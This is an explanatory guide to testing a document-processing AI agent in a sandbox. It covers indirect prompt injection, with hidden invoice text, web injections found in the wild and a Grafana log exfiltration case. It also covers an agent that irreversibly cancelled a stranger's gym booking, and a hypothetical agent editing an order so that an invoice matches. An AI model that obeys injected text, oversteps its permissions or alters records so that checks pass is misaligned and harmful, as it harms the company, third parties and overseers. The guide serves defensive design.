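# Sandboxing AI processing of sensitive documents before connecting it to production systems

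## What an AI document sandbox is and what it has to stop

An AI document sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an organisation runs an AI agent on documents before connecting the agent to production systems. An agent is a language model that can call tools to complete a task, such as running code, querying a database or sending email. The sandbox limits what the agent and its code can read, change and reach. Production systems are the live accounting, email and records systems outside the sandbox, where entries, messages and payments have real effects.

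Organisations hold large numbers of invoices, contracts, insurance claims, medical records and personnel files. Staff read these and enter what they find into a production system, and an AI agent can attempt both the reading and the data entry. A sandbox lets the organisation see how well the agent does this and what goes wrong, while its mistakes affect only test records. Regulators use "AI sandbox" differently, to mean a legal arrangement that lets companies try out products under official supervision.

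In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice rules out most of the work described above. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so many organisations have evidently gone beyond it. An organisation that intends to do the same needs evidence about its own agent and its own documents, and a sandbox is the cheapest place to collect it.

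### One invoice, from the inbox to the payment

A hypothetical company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month by email, as PDF or Word files. Its agent extracts the supplier, the amount and the bank account from each invoice, checks them against the order in the accounting system and prepares the payment.

Anyone who knows a company's email address can send it an invoice as an attachment, and the sender controls every byte of the file. An intruder who has taken over an honest supplier's computer has the same control.

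A parser, the program that turns a file into text, then opens the attachment. If the PDF is a scan, text-recognition software reads the picture of the page instead. The extracted text can differ a good deal from what a clerk sees on the screen. A parser extracts white letters on a white background, one-point type and notes in the file's metadata like any other text, although the clerk can't see them. Text recognition narrows this gap because it works from the image, but some attacks put instructions into images in a form that people overlook and models can still read.

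Next the text goes into the model's context, the single running input from which the model produces its next output. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that follows. The context already holds the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. Some agents add material from a reference database, and some generate reasoning first. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to give it, and ordinary software executes the call. The result goes back into the context and the cycle starts again.

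For the invoice agent, one call might look up order 7731 and the next might create a payment of €4,180 to a specified account. The model only produces text, and a program acts on that text in the accounting system, so the organisation can put a check between the two. The results of these calls also enter the model's context, so a supplier's name or an order note can bring in text written by an outsider even when the invoice itself is harmless.

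The pipeline produces a prepared payment and perhaps a short note for the person who approves it. It also leaves copies in log entries, in temporary files and, if an outside company hosts the model, in everything it sent to that company's servers.

The weak point in this chain is the context. Markers separate the developer's instructions from the invoice text, but the model processes everything as one sequence. Wang and colleagues explain that no mechanism gives one part authority over another, the way an operating system keeps an ordinary program out of an administrator's files. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone places instructions in content the model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Unlike a direct injection, where the attacker types to the model, an indirect one requires no account or access, only a way to get a file in among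 the documents being processed.

An invoice agent cannot protect itself by ignoring what its documents contain, because the amount and account number in the file have to determine the payment. Wang and colleagues call such work context-dependent, and they found that many defences do well on existing benchmarks by suppressing the content it requires. Google's engineers do not expect to solve indirect injection once and move on, as Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. An organisation therefore has to assume that the agent will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, and limit the harm it can do when that happens.

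### Four places to set a limit

The company can set limits on its invoice agent in four places, and none of them depends on the model behaving well.

- **The documents.** The company chooses which files enter the sandbox and how much real information they contain.
- **The machine and its files.** Parser, agent and any code the agent writes run on some computer, and the company decides what else on that computer they can read or alter.
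- **The routes out.** These include network connections and every other path by which data can leave, together with the credentials (keys, tokens and passwords) that let their holder act on a system elsewhere.
- **The connected systems.** During testing, stand-ins take the place of the accounting and email systems. A stand-in is a mock service or test copy that answers the agent as the real system would.

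Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, instead sort the literature by five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, and the whole system and its environment. They classify each attack by the boundary where isolation first fails. Their scheme suits a survey of attacks, while the four-part division follows the controls that an IT department can configure. The invoice agent works alone, so the boundary between agents does not apply. The boundary between user and agent, where content either remains data or starts to control the agent, lies inside the model's context, where firewall rules and file permissions have no effect.

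They argue that agents become safer when software enforces the boundaries, rather than the prompt. They also stress that a failure at one boundary spreads to the next. Both points apply to document sandboxes. An intruder who takes over the invoice parser may find a stored password on the same machine and use it to log in to the accounting system, so neglecting one of four boundaries can cause the other three to fail.

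### Instructions inside an invoice

Suppose a stationery invoice for €4,180 looks normal on screen, but a line of white text below the total says that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number for its record, and says all its open invoices are due today. A model that follows this text will call the tool that edits supplier records. In the sandbox, the call goes to a stand-in for the real tool, so no money is at risk. Once the model is connected to production, permissions on the accounting system have to prevent the change. An agent without permission to edit supplier records cannot redirect payments that way, whatever text it has read.

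A different hidden line might ask the agent to send the other invoices in the batch to an outside address. Restricting where the agent can send data is the control that stops this, and the choice of documents determines how much could be stolen. Isolating the machine helps little in either case, because the agent uses tools it already has instead of breaking into anything. The danger grows with the combination of what the agent can read and where it can send or write data.

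Evidence of how often people try this comes almost entirely from web pages, which are easy to collect. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a 32 per cent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google searched monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of two to three billion pages per snapshot, for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Because a simple search mostly found articles about prompt injection, Google used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage belonged to the page or looked out of place, and people reviewed the results.

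The 32 per cent is a relative increase in one category of detections. Google published no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Much of what the staff found was mild, such as pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, and requests that AI systems leave a site alone. The few attempts to steal data or delete files seemed to come mostly from individuals who were experimenting, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published. The search would also have missed unusual wording and most social media.

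In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one page in 100,000. Most came from a small number of recurring templates. Roughly 70 per cent of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

They also measured how often models obey. In 5,200 controlled runs with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8 per cent, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate was lower when the page kept its structure. If documents behave like web pages, which the experiment did not test, a parser that reduces a Word file to plain text makes the attack somewhat easier. An attacker can also try more than once. If each of twenty invoices has an independent 8 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 81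 per cent.

In March 2026 Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published telemetry and catalogued 22 techniques for building and hiding injections. In 28.6 per cent of detections the attackers only wanted to make a model produce nonsense, and in 14.2 per cent they wanted to destroy data. One hidden comment directed agents to a payment page to send $5,000. Not all injections were hidden, and the most common delivery method, at 37.8 per cent, was plain visible text. Unit 42's text and charts disagree on some of the shares (bypassing content moderation is 9.5 per cent in one and 5.5 per cent in the other), so the figures are good for rough proportions only.

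The case nearest to an invoice agent is an advertisement for "military glasses" that Unit 42 reported in December 2025, because it targeted an automated approval step like the one the invoice company plans to build. The page contained 24 separate injection attempts, several of them labelled by technique in the code, and all of them tried to make an automated ad checker approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an ad checker in real use. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports ten more verified examples on live sites, including attempts at financial fraud and at stealing the keys that give access to online services. Both companies sell protection against these attacks, which is a reason to rely more on the examples they found than on how they describe them.

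These studies show that the attempts are real, but rare on the open web and mostly crude. They document no successful theft from a business agent and provide little evidence about email. An attack on a web page reaches whatever AI system happens to visit, whereas someone who sends a fraudulent invoice has chosen the company and may know a good deal about how it pays its bills. The attack rate for web pages is therefore a poor guide to the rate for such senders.

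### Files that attack the parser

The second failure doesn't require a language model. A PDF can contain an embedded image whose stated size is false. If a bug makes the parser use that size without checking it, the parser writes past the memory it reserved and runs code that the sender put in the file. The sender then has the same access rights as the parser, including access to the folder with the month's other 9,999 invoices if the parser could read it.

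This is an old problem in computer security, and better models don't help because the damage happens before the model reads anything. Text-recognition programs and image decoders carry the same risk, as does any script the agent writes, for instance to unpack an unusual attachment. The boundary around the machine and its files matters most here, so the parser should run where there is little to read and nothing worth altering. Closing the routes out adds a second layer of protection, because an intruder on a machine with no connection has trouble sending data out.

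### Mistakes with nobody attacking

A German supplier writes €1,250 as "1.250,00", and the agent records 1.25. The agent prepares a payment for a credit note, which looks much like an invoice but reduces what the company owes. A supplier has sold its claims to a finance company, two account numbers appear on the page, and the agent picks the wrong one.

Mistakes like these will probably be the most common of the five failures, and they matter because the agent handles so many invoices. An agent that handles 99.5 per cent of invoices correctly still gets 50 wrong every month. The order check will catch some of these, as with the €1.25, but it will not catch a wrong account number if the order does not contain one.

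Stand-ins for the connected systems keep such errors from costing money during the test. They don't correct the errors, but they let the company compare each prepared payment with the right answer and learn the error rate, and which kinds of invoice cause the errors, before anyone gets paid. Errors also spread from one system to another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how one agent's invented output can pass to other components that accept it as true. An invoice amount entered wrongly in the accounts will turn up again in the cash forecast and the tax return, where nobody is looking at the original PDF.

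### When the agent does too much

Even an agent that understands its task and faces no attacker can do something nobody wanted in order to finish. This is usually called specification gaming. The agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with the intention behind it. The six agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require restarts.

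In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about a real case in which an AI assistant booked gym classes beyond the period the gym allowed, then removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The directorate took its facts from an ABC News report published the day before and mentioned no investigation of its own.

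IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* (2026) reports that a user, identified only as Andrew, was experimenting with OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a model carry out tasks by itself. Andrew was fourth in the queue for a class and asked whether he could move up. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place. When he told it to undo this, it replied that the person would have to rejoin at the back.

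Accounts of the request differ slightly. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up. In that version the agent carried out an order by bad means, while in the other it responded to a question by taking an irreversible action. The difference matters for assigning blame, but it matters less for the design of a sandbox, because the booking software allowed the cancellation either way. The website showed members the limits, but the software did not enforce them, and it never checked whether a cancellation came from the person who had made the booking.

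Instructions help, but they cannot be the only limit on an agent, because nobody can list in advance everything it must not do. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* rejects the idea that the user should have given better instructions, asking whether he was supposed to request a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list".

The invoice agent could fail in the same way. A supplier bills for 440 units on an order for 400. The agent's task is to get the month's invoices matched and ready, and it has permission to write to the orders, so it changes the order to 440 and the invoice matches. The accounting software may not show clerks a button for editing a closed order, even though the interface the agent uses accepts the edit, as the gym's did.

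The boundary at the connected systems has to stop this edit, so the accounting system should refuse it regardless of who asks or why. In the sandbox, a stand-in for the accounting system records the attempt. The stand-in has to copy the real system's gaps as well as its rules, because if it rejects an edit that the real system would accept, the company won't discover the gap.

### Data that leaks from the test itself

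The fifth failure is exposure of the documents' contents, which can happen even when the agent works correctly. If an outside provider hosts the model, the text of every invoice goes to that provider, and the contract may let it keep the text for a time. The company's developers may turn on detailed logging to find out why the agent misreads credit notes. The logs then fill with names and account numbers, and many more people can read them than can access the accounting system. The team may also circulate a report on the test that includes a dozen of the invoices as examples.

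Leaking real documents during a test is awkward if they are invoices, but it can break the law if they are medical or personnel files, even though the test was meant to improve safety. The sandbox boundary limits what can leak through the AI provider, the logs and the released results. Testing with documents that describe no real people gives more protection, because a leak would then expose nobody's personal information.

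An attacker can use the same channels. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Noma disclosed in Grafana, a widely used program for monitoring computer systems. Noma's researchers put instructions into web addresses, which Grafana recorded in its logs. When Grafana's AI assistant processed the logs, it followed the instructions and sent out financial and customer data inside requests for images. A patch has since fixed the flaw. This was a researchers' demonstration, and Freestone, an executive at a data-security vendor, reports no victims, but it shows that logs can be an input as well as an output and that a request to load an image can carry data out.

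### What passes through all four boundaries

Some harmful documents break no rule that a sandbox can enforce. For example, a fraudster might send an invoice in a real supplier's name, with the correct order number and amount but the fraudster's own bank account. The agent reads the invoice accurately, matches it to the order and prepares the payment as the company designed it to. The invoice is false, but it contains no injection or exploit for the sandbox to stop.

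Comparing the account on the invoice with the one on file would reveal the mismatch, and a sandbox test can show whether the agent makes that comparison. But suppliers do change banks, and the invoice can't prove that this one has. Someone has to phone the supplier, using a number the company had before the invoice came.

An injected instruction can also succeed without the agent taking any forbidden action. Suppose an agent is writing a note for the manager who approves payments, and the invoice contains hidden instructions to say that purchasing has already agreed to the higher price. If the agent complies, the note still goes to the right person through the right channel, no files change, and no data leaks. Unit 42 found similar instructions on websites. A site for a spa in Costa Rica contained hidden instructions to write only favourable reviews, and a personal page had instructions for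 screening software to rate its owner "extremely qualified".

The manager can partly avoid this problem with invoices by comparing the figures with the order and leaving the note unread. But for a contract, an insurance claim or a job applicant's file, the summary is often the only output, and a manager who has to read the original to check it saves very little time.

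## Choose the documents for the test: real, masked or synthetic

Before building the sandbox, the company has to decide which documents to put in it, because that choice limits how much a leak can reveal. Real documents come straight from the invoice archive. Masked documents are real ones with the identifying or confidential details removed or replaced. Synthetic documents are generated and describe no real person or transaction.

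| | Synthetic | Masked | Real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realism | Only the variations someone thought of | True layouts, altered details | True layouts, scans and errors |
| Harm if leaked | Almost none | Whatever the masking missed or the remaining text gives away | Full |
| Cost | Work at the start, then almost nothing per document | Software and many hours of checking | Cheap to copy, expensive to protect |
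| Position under EU data-protection law | Outside it, if the facts are invented | Usually still inside it | Fully inside it |

### Real invoices create a second archive

Real invoices contain things that few people would think to invent, such as two invoices scanned into one file, or a clerk's handwritten correction on top of the total. The accounting system also records what the company paid on each one, so testers can check the AI's output against those records. The error rate on real invoices is therefore the best estimate of the error rate in production.

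But the test environment becomes a second store of confidential data, often a badly guarded one. Singh and Bidasaria, in *AI strategy blind spot*, describe a developer who needs realistic data quickly and copies some from production because that is the easiest source. The copy can then stay for years in a system that everyone regards as temporary. They give no figures, but a Hungarian case shows what can result.

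In April 2018 a server failed at Digi, a large internet and television provider, and the company copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but did not delete the database. In September 2019 a hacker accessed the data of about 322,000 people and sent Digi one line from the test database as proof. He meant no harm, and Digi offered him a reward, but the Hungarian data-protection authority fined the company 100 million forints, about €248,000. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the authority found that Digi's failure to delete the database had directly allowed the breach. The facts come from *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union also set out when such copies are lawful.

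### How to mask an invoice

The company has to mask the documents before they enter the sandbox, on a machine it already trusts with the originals. If the masking software sends text to a hosted language model, unmasked text leaves the company.

The team starts by listing what could identify someone or reveal a secret. The list includes names, addresses, bank accounts and tax numbers, as well as less obvious items such as signatures, logos and printed payment codes. Searching for exact matches with the company's supplier records will find many of these, and short rules can detect bank accounts and tax numbers, which follow fixed patterns. A model trained to recognise names then searches for any that remain, such as the name of the driver who signed for a delivery.

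Next, the team gives each identifier the same substitute wherever it occurs. If Müller Papier becomes Adler Büro on the invoice, it has to become Adler Büro on the order, in the supplier record and in the covering email. Otherwise the agent will report a mismatch that the masking created. All four redaction designs in *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) use consistent placeholders. A substitute bank account number also needs valid check digits, and dates on related documents should move by the same number of days so that due dates still match the payment terms.

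Picking substitutes at random is safer than computing them from the originals, because anyone who knows the formula could run it on a list of known accounts and compare the results. The table that links originals to substitutes stays outside the sandbox, since anyone who obtained it could reverse the masking. If the software misses a real name, realistic substitutes also hide it better than black bars do, because it is hard to pick out among hundreds of invented names.

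A PDF or Word document can contain information that isn't visible on the page, such as its author's name, comments, tracked changes and attachments. A scan often has an invisible layer of recognised text behind the picture. A black rectangle drawn over a bank account number may leave the digits underneath, where a parser will read them. To mask a scan, the software has to paint over the pixels and rebuild the text layer. File names also need checking.

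The most thorough method is to turn each masked page into an image and build a new file from the images. This turns every invoice into a scan and removes all hidden content, including white text. The team can't use these invoices to test how the agent handles hidden instructions, so it has to make hostile documents separately.

Last, people read a random sample and look for sensitive details that the masking missed. If they check 300 invoices and find none, the true share of invoices with such details could still be about 1 per cent, or 100 in 10,000. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives the approximate upper limit at 95 per cent confidence.) Reviewers also miss things. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 people were asked to redact extracts from documents. On average, they covered 89.4 per cent of the items that the researchers considered sensitive in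 any context, and 47.7 per cent of those whose sensitivity depends on the context. Some participants redacted nearly all of the context-dependent items and others hardly any, so before the review begins, the company should settle in writing which details are confidential, such as unit prices. Searching the masked files for every name and account in the supplier records will catch some of what the reviewers miss.

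### How much automated masking misses

Detailed measurements on real files come mostly from medicine. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve masking systems on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. Trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes, and the main measure was recall, the share of these that a system removed.

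Fixed text patterns removed 57.4 per cent. Two programs built for the purpose, Stanford's TiDE and OpenMed PII, removed 75.9 and 80.1 per cent, though TiDE ran without the list of patient details it normally uses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model, removed 96.0 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 removed 98.3 per cent, but it also blanked out 2,264 passages that the annotators hadn't marked, compared with 679 for Sonnet. Such over-redaction would matter for invoices, because an agent can't match an invoice to an order if masking has removed the item descriptions.

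The models did worse on some types of identifier than the overall figures suggest. Dates made up 72 per cent of the identifiers, and for unusual identification numbers the best models reached only 50 to 78 per cent. Sonnet also missed 61 local terms, mostly abbreviations for the hospital and names of its buildings. When the researchers named these categories in the instructions, the number fell to 13, but they measured the improvement on the same notes in which they had found the categories. The annotators had overlooked local terms too. An expert reviewed 49 removals that had been counted as errors and found that all of them were real identifiers. An invoice company should expect the same trouble with buyers' initials, cost-centre codes and nicknames for its sites, and name these categories in the instructions from the start.

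Recall also varies from one test set to the next. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that the same detector scored 97.8 per cent on one synthetic benchmark and 90.3 per cent on another, and cautions that the second benchmark is not a clinical validation. Business documents may be harder than the usual test material. Brynjólfsson and colleagues found a median of 3 to 7 marked items per sample in three common benchmarks, compared with 108 in their own collection, which includes an invoice, a remittance advice and an insurance claim form. The best models averaged 0.71 on that collection, where 1 means perfect redaction and removing too much also lowers the score. Although this score is not a recall figure, it is a reason to measure any tool on the company's own invoices before believing a vendor's percentage.

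If the software does reach 99 per cent, it misses about 600 of the 60,000 identifiers in ten thousand invoices with six identifiers each. If the misses are independent, about 5.9 per cent of the invoices (1 − 0.99⁶) still carry at least one identifier. At Sonnet's 96 per cent, the same calculation gives 2,400 missed identifiers, with at least one left in 21.7 per cent of the invoices.

Misses are unlikely to be independent, since a layout that the software misreads once will probably be misread every month. In the extreme case, all 600 misses fall on 100 invoices from a few suppliers, and the software removes nothing from any of them. This is worse for those suppliers but easier to discover if reviewers check some invoices from each supplier as well as a random sample.

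Masked documents can still be useful for testing. *Redakto* (2026), which describes a masking tool from the Berlin University of Applied Sciences, reports that masked legal and medical texts scored on par with the originals on the language-model tasks tested. But an agent that matches invoices to orders depends on exact numbers, so the company should compare the agent's results on a few invoices before and after masking.

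### Identifying people from what is left

Even when every direct identifier has been removed, a language model with web search can sometimes identify a person from the rest of the text. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used public facts about real people to generate 822 interviews about work, removed direct identifiers and told 15 model configurations to identify the speakers. The five strongest named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of cases. Wen and Li then masked the remaining named entities in a sample of interviews that models could identify. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3 per cent of that sample. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy.

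The people in this experiment were easy to identify because they had all introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their own pages. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real anonymised interviews released by the AI company Anthropic, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. This figure is also uncertain, because nobody has published the interviewees' true identities.

Neither percentage transfers directly to invoices. Once the names are gone, a bill for forty boxes of paper identifies nobody, but a bill for servicing one particular scanner in a small town may point to a single supplier. If the customer is a public body that publishes its payments, the amount and date could be enough to identify the supplier. Medical and personnel files are more exposed, because what happened to someone can identify them. Palacios and colleagues cite a case in which news reports were enough to match 35 of 81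 named patients to Washington State hospital records that contained no names or addresses. The company should protect masked versions of such files as if they were the originals.

### What synthetic documents leave out

A leaked synthetic invoice harms no supplier, and testers can check the agent's answer against the amount the generator wrote. But it is hard to make the invoices varied enough. Brynjólfsson and colleagues used language models to invent details for their benchmark and had to correct a long list of telltale patterns. Surnames repeated, company names began with "Harbor", account numbers ran 123456, and log entries fell exactly on the hour. Such tidy data can make an agent look more accurate than it is, since copying 123456 is easier than copying a real account number from a bad scan. They got better results by combining the models with a program that supplies random names and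 numbers.

A larger gap comes from oddities nobody thought to generate. A developer may think of German number formats and credit notes, but the clerks who process the invoices know many others. The company can ask them to describe every strange invoice they see for a month, then turn each description into a template.

Text written by software can still describe real people. Readers who compared Wen and Li's generated interviews with real ones guessed right 49.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The generated interviews were still about real people, and the models identified many of them. A generator that receives real invoices as examples can likewise copy a supplier or an unusual order into its output. The company therefore has to invent the facts as well as the wording, and search the output for entries from its supplier records.

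### What the law allows

Invoices contain personal data when they name a contact person or come from a sole trader, and medical and personnel files contain far more. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to tests that use such data. Under Article 5(1), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. It must also limit the data to what its purpose requires. Real invoices are therefore hard to justify if the organisation can answer its question with synthetic ones.

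In the Digi judgment, the CJEU held that copying customer data into a test database is further processing, and that the copy is lawful if it is compatible with the original purpose. Article 6(4) lists what to consider:

- the link between the two purposes
- the context in which the organisation collected the data
- how sensitive the data are
- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- the safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing identifiers in a way that only separately held information can reverse).

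The Court saw a specific link between correcting errors in a subscriber database and providing the service to subscribers, and no indication that the data were sensitive. It left the final assessment to the Hungarian court.

Testing a new AI agent on old invoices is probably harder to justify than repairing the database that holds them, because it is further from the original purpose. The sensitivity of medical or personnel files also counts against the company. Before copying anything, the company should write down how the test relates to the original purpose and which safeguards apply. Masking helps, but the masked invoices remain personal data for the company as long as it keeps the table that reverses the masking.

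American hospitals and health insurers follow HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes two ways to de-identify records. The Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method* (2019) explains one of them, Expert Determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a person is "very small", taking into account other reasonably available information, and document the methods and results.

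The other route, Safe Harbor, requires removing eighteen categories of identifiers, as John D. Cook's *HIPAA De-identification Expert* explains. Parts of an identifier count too, so a data set with patients' initials or the last four digits of a social security number fails, according to a summary on JD Supra. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Palacios and colleagues note that the last of the eighteen categories covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, which includes local abbreviations like those the models missed. Software with 96 per cent recall does not satisfy Safe Harbor without further checking.

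Article 59 of the EU AI Act permits some tests on personal data collected for other purposes, but only in a regulatory sandbox, a legal arrangement under official supervision (European Commission, *Article 59*). The system being tested must safeguard a substantial public interest in one of the listed areas, which include health, the environment, energy, transport and public administration. The personal data must be necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must not be an effective substitute.

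The developer must keep the data in a "functionally separate, isolated and protected" environment under its own control, which only authorised persons can access. The processing may not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned, and nobody may share personal data created in the sandbox outside it. The developer must monitor for high risks and be able to stop the processing. It must delete the data when its participation or the retention period ends. Other duties cover logs, technical documentation and a short public summary. All other GDPR obligations still apply, as the European Commission's *Recital 140* confirms.

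The 2026 revision of the AI Act did not change these conditions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the neighbouring Articles 57, 58 and 60 and inserts an Article 60a, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to Article 59. The Omnibus gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have a regulatory sandbox running. It also lets more organisations process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not give general permission to test on medical or personnel files.

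A hospital developing a diagnostic system might qualify for Article 59, but a private company that pays stationery bills won't. The company can still use the article's conditions as a checklist, because separation, restricted access and prompt deletion are the kind of safeguards that count in its favour under Article 6(4) of the GDPR.

### Start with synthetic documents

The company should begin with synthetic invoices, because a leak is most likely in the first weeks, when developers have detailed logging switched on and nobody has yet checked whether data can get out. Synthetic invoices are enough to find broken connections, misread number formats and missing permissions. Hostile documents should be synthetic throughout the project.

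Once the sandbox has passed its own checks, the team can use masked invoices to find what the templates left out. The team should include every large supplier and every unusual format it can find. If the agent misreads 0.3 per cent of the synthetic invoices and 2 per cent of the masked ones, the team should look for variations missing from the templates, and can turn each one it finds into a new template.

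Real invoices come last, in a small batch, for questions that masked ones can't answer, such as how well the system reads handwriting or bad scans in which the masking software can't reliably find the identifiers. Only real documents give a trustworthy error rate, but early runs mostly reveal faults in the setup, and an error rate from a half-built system is out of date a week later. The final measurement needs more documents if errors are rare.

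### Delete every copy

Digi told the Court that it had kept its test database through an oversight. The Court said this was irrelevant, because an organisation may keep personal data in a test database only as long as the tests and corrections require. The organisation must also be able to prove that it complied, so the company should set a deletion date and name someone responsible before it copies the first invoice.

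Deleting the invoice files leaves other copies to delete. The parser has produced a text version of each invoice, and text recognition may have saved an image of every page. If the agent searches its documents, there is also an index, which often stores passages of the original text next to the numbers that represent their meaning, so a deleted invoice can still turn up in search results. There are more copies in the logs, backups, error reports, whatever the model provider keeps, and the spreadsheet used to compare the agent's answers with the right ones.

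The simplest solution is to keep all of this on storage used only for the test and erase that storage as a whole. Where that isn't possible, every derived file and index entry should carry the number of the invoice it came from, so a script can find and remove them together. The company can check the deletion by planting a unique false record beforehand, such as an invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist, and searching for it afterwards. If the search finds the record in an index or a backup, real invoices are probably there too.

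The company will want to keep evidence of how the agent performed. Document numbers, error types and scores are usually enough, without names or bank details. If an error is worth keeping as an example, the team can recreate it in a synthetic invoice and delete the original with the rest.

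## Isolate the machine, the files and each document

Once the company has chosen its test documents, it needs somewhere to process them. The invoice passes through a parser, then the agent, and then a person decides what to keep. At each step, the company should assume that a hostile document has already taken over the software, and limit what that software can reach.

### Convert each file in a process of its own

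The parser is the riskiest component because it handles bytes that a stranger wrote, but it only needs to read one file and write one result. The company can therefore run it in a separate process without a network connection, credentials or access to the other invoices. An attacker who exploits a bug in the parser then controls a process that can access only the attacker's own invoice.

The conversion takes four steps:

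1. An intake program copies the attachment into an empty work area without opening it.
2. The parser starts there, with fixed limits on memory, running time and output size, and turns the file into text and an image of each page.
3. A separate program checks the result and accepts only text of limited length and a limited number of images in one simple format.
4. The system destroys the work area and passes the converted result to the agent.

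The limits in step 2 stop a small file from filling the disk when it is unpacked. The check in step 3 is necessary because a parser under an attacker's control can write anything, including a malformed image that exploits a flaw in the next program to open it. None of these steps removes hidden instructions. White text on a white background survives the conversion, which is necessary if the company wants to test how the agent handles it.

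Some files will make the parser fail, and the company has to decide beforehand how the system should respond. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes a June 2024 test of document uploads to ChatGPT, which Sean Park ran for the security company Trend Micro. A link in an Excel file caused an error in the sandbox. The web service behind the sandbox mishandled the error, and the user saw a general message that hid the cause. A patch followed in December. Park thinks attackers might use such failures to get in, though the only effect he describes is an error message. If an invoice breaks the parser, the system should record why and send the invoice to a clerk, and it should never retry the file with fewer restrictions.

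Withholding the original file from the agent can reduce accuracy somewhat. In *StagedWorkspace*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about some 697 PDF US Treasury bulletins. GPT-5.4 answered 58.6 per cent correctly when it could use only the parsed text, and 64.7 per cent when it could also open the PDFs. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 53.8 to 57.8 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 54.9 to 63.9 per cent, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant. Page images should recover much of the layout that plain text loses, and the company can measure the effect on its own invoices.

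### Containers, microVMs and confidential machines

The parser and the agent both need a boundary around them. Types of boundary differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer running the parser and agent. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs access these through system calls to the kernel.

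A container is a process that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel. An attacker in one container may be able to use a bug in that kernel to reach the host and every other container. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. It intercepts the container's system calls, so the attacker has to get past gVisor before attacking the host. However, researchers have found vulnerabilities in the part of gVisor that handles network traffic.

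*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a set of healthcare agents that run this way. The paper puts the added delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection, compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to respond. Reading files in sequence is about 20 to 40 per cent slower. *Sandlock* (2026) mentions compatibility problems with some programming tools, so before choosing gVisor, the company should check that its parser runs properly under it.

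A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, started for one task. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, provides it with simulated hardware. As *SideKernel* (2026) explains, the advantage is that code in the microVM cannot reach the host's kernel directly and would have to break through the monitor first. Amazon runs its customers' code in microVMs, using a monitor called Firecracker. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a Firecracker machine boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds, which is fast enough to give every job its own microVM.

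In a confidential virtual machine, the processor hides the machine's memory from the host, so whoever runs the host can't read the documents being processed. The processor can also sign a statement of which software the machine loaded, which an outsider can check. This process, called attestation, added less than 1 per cent overhead in tests that Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) ran for *KNOX*, a design for regulatory sandboxes.

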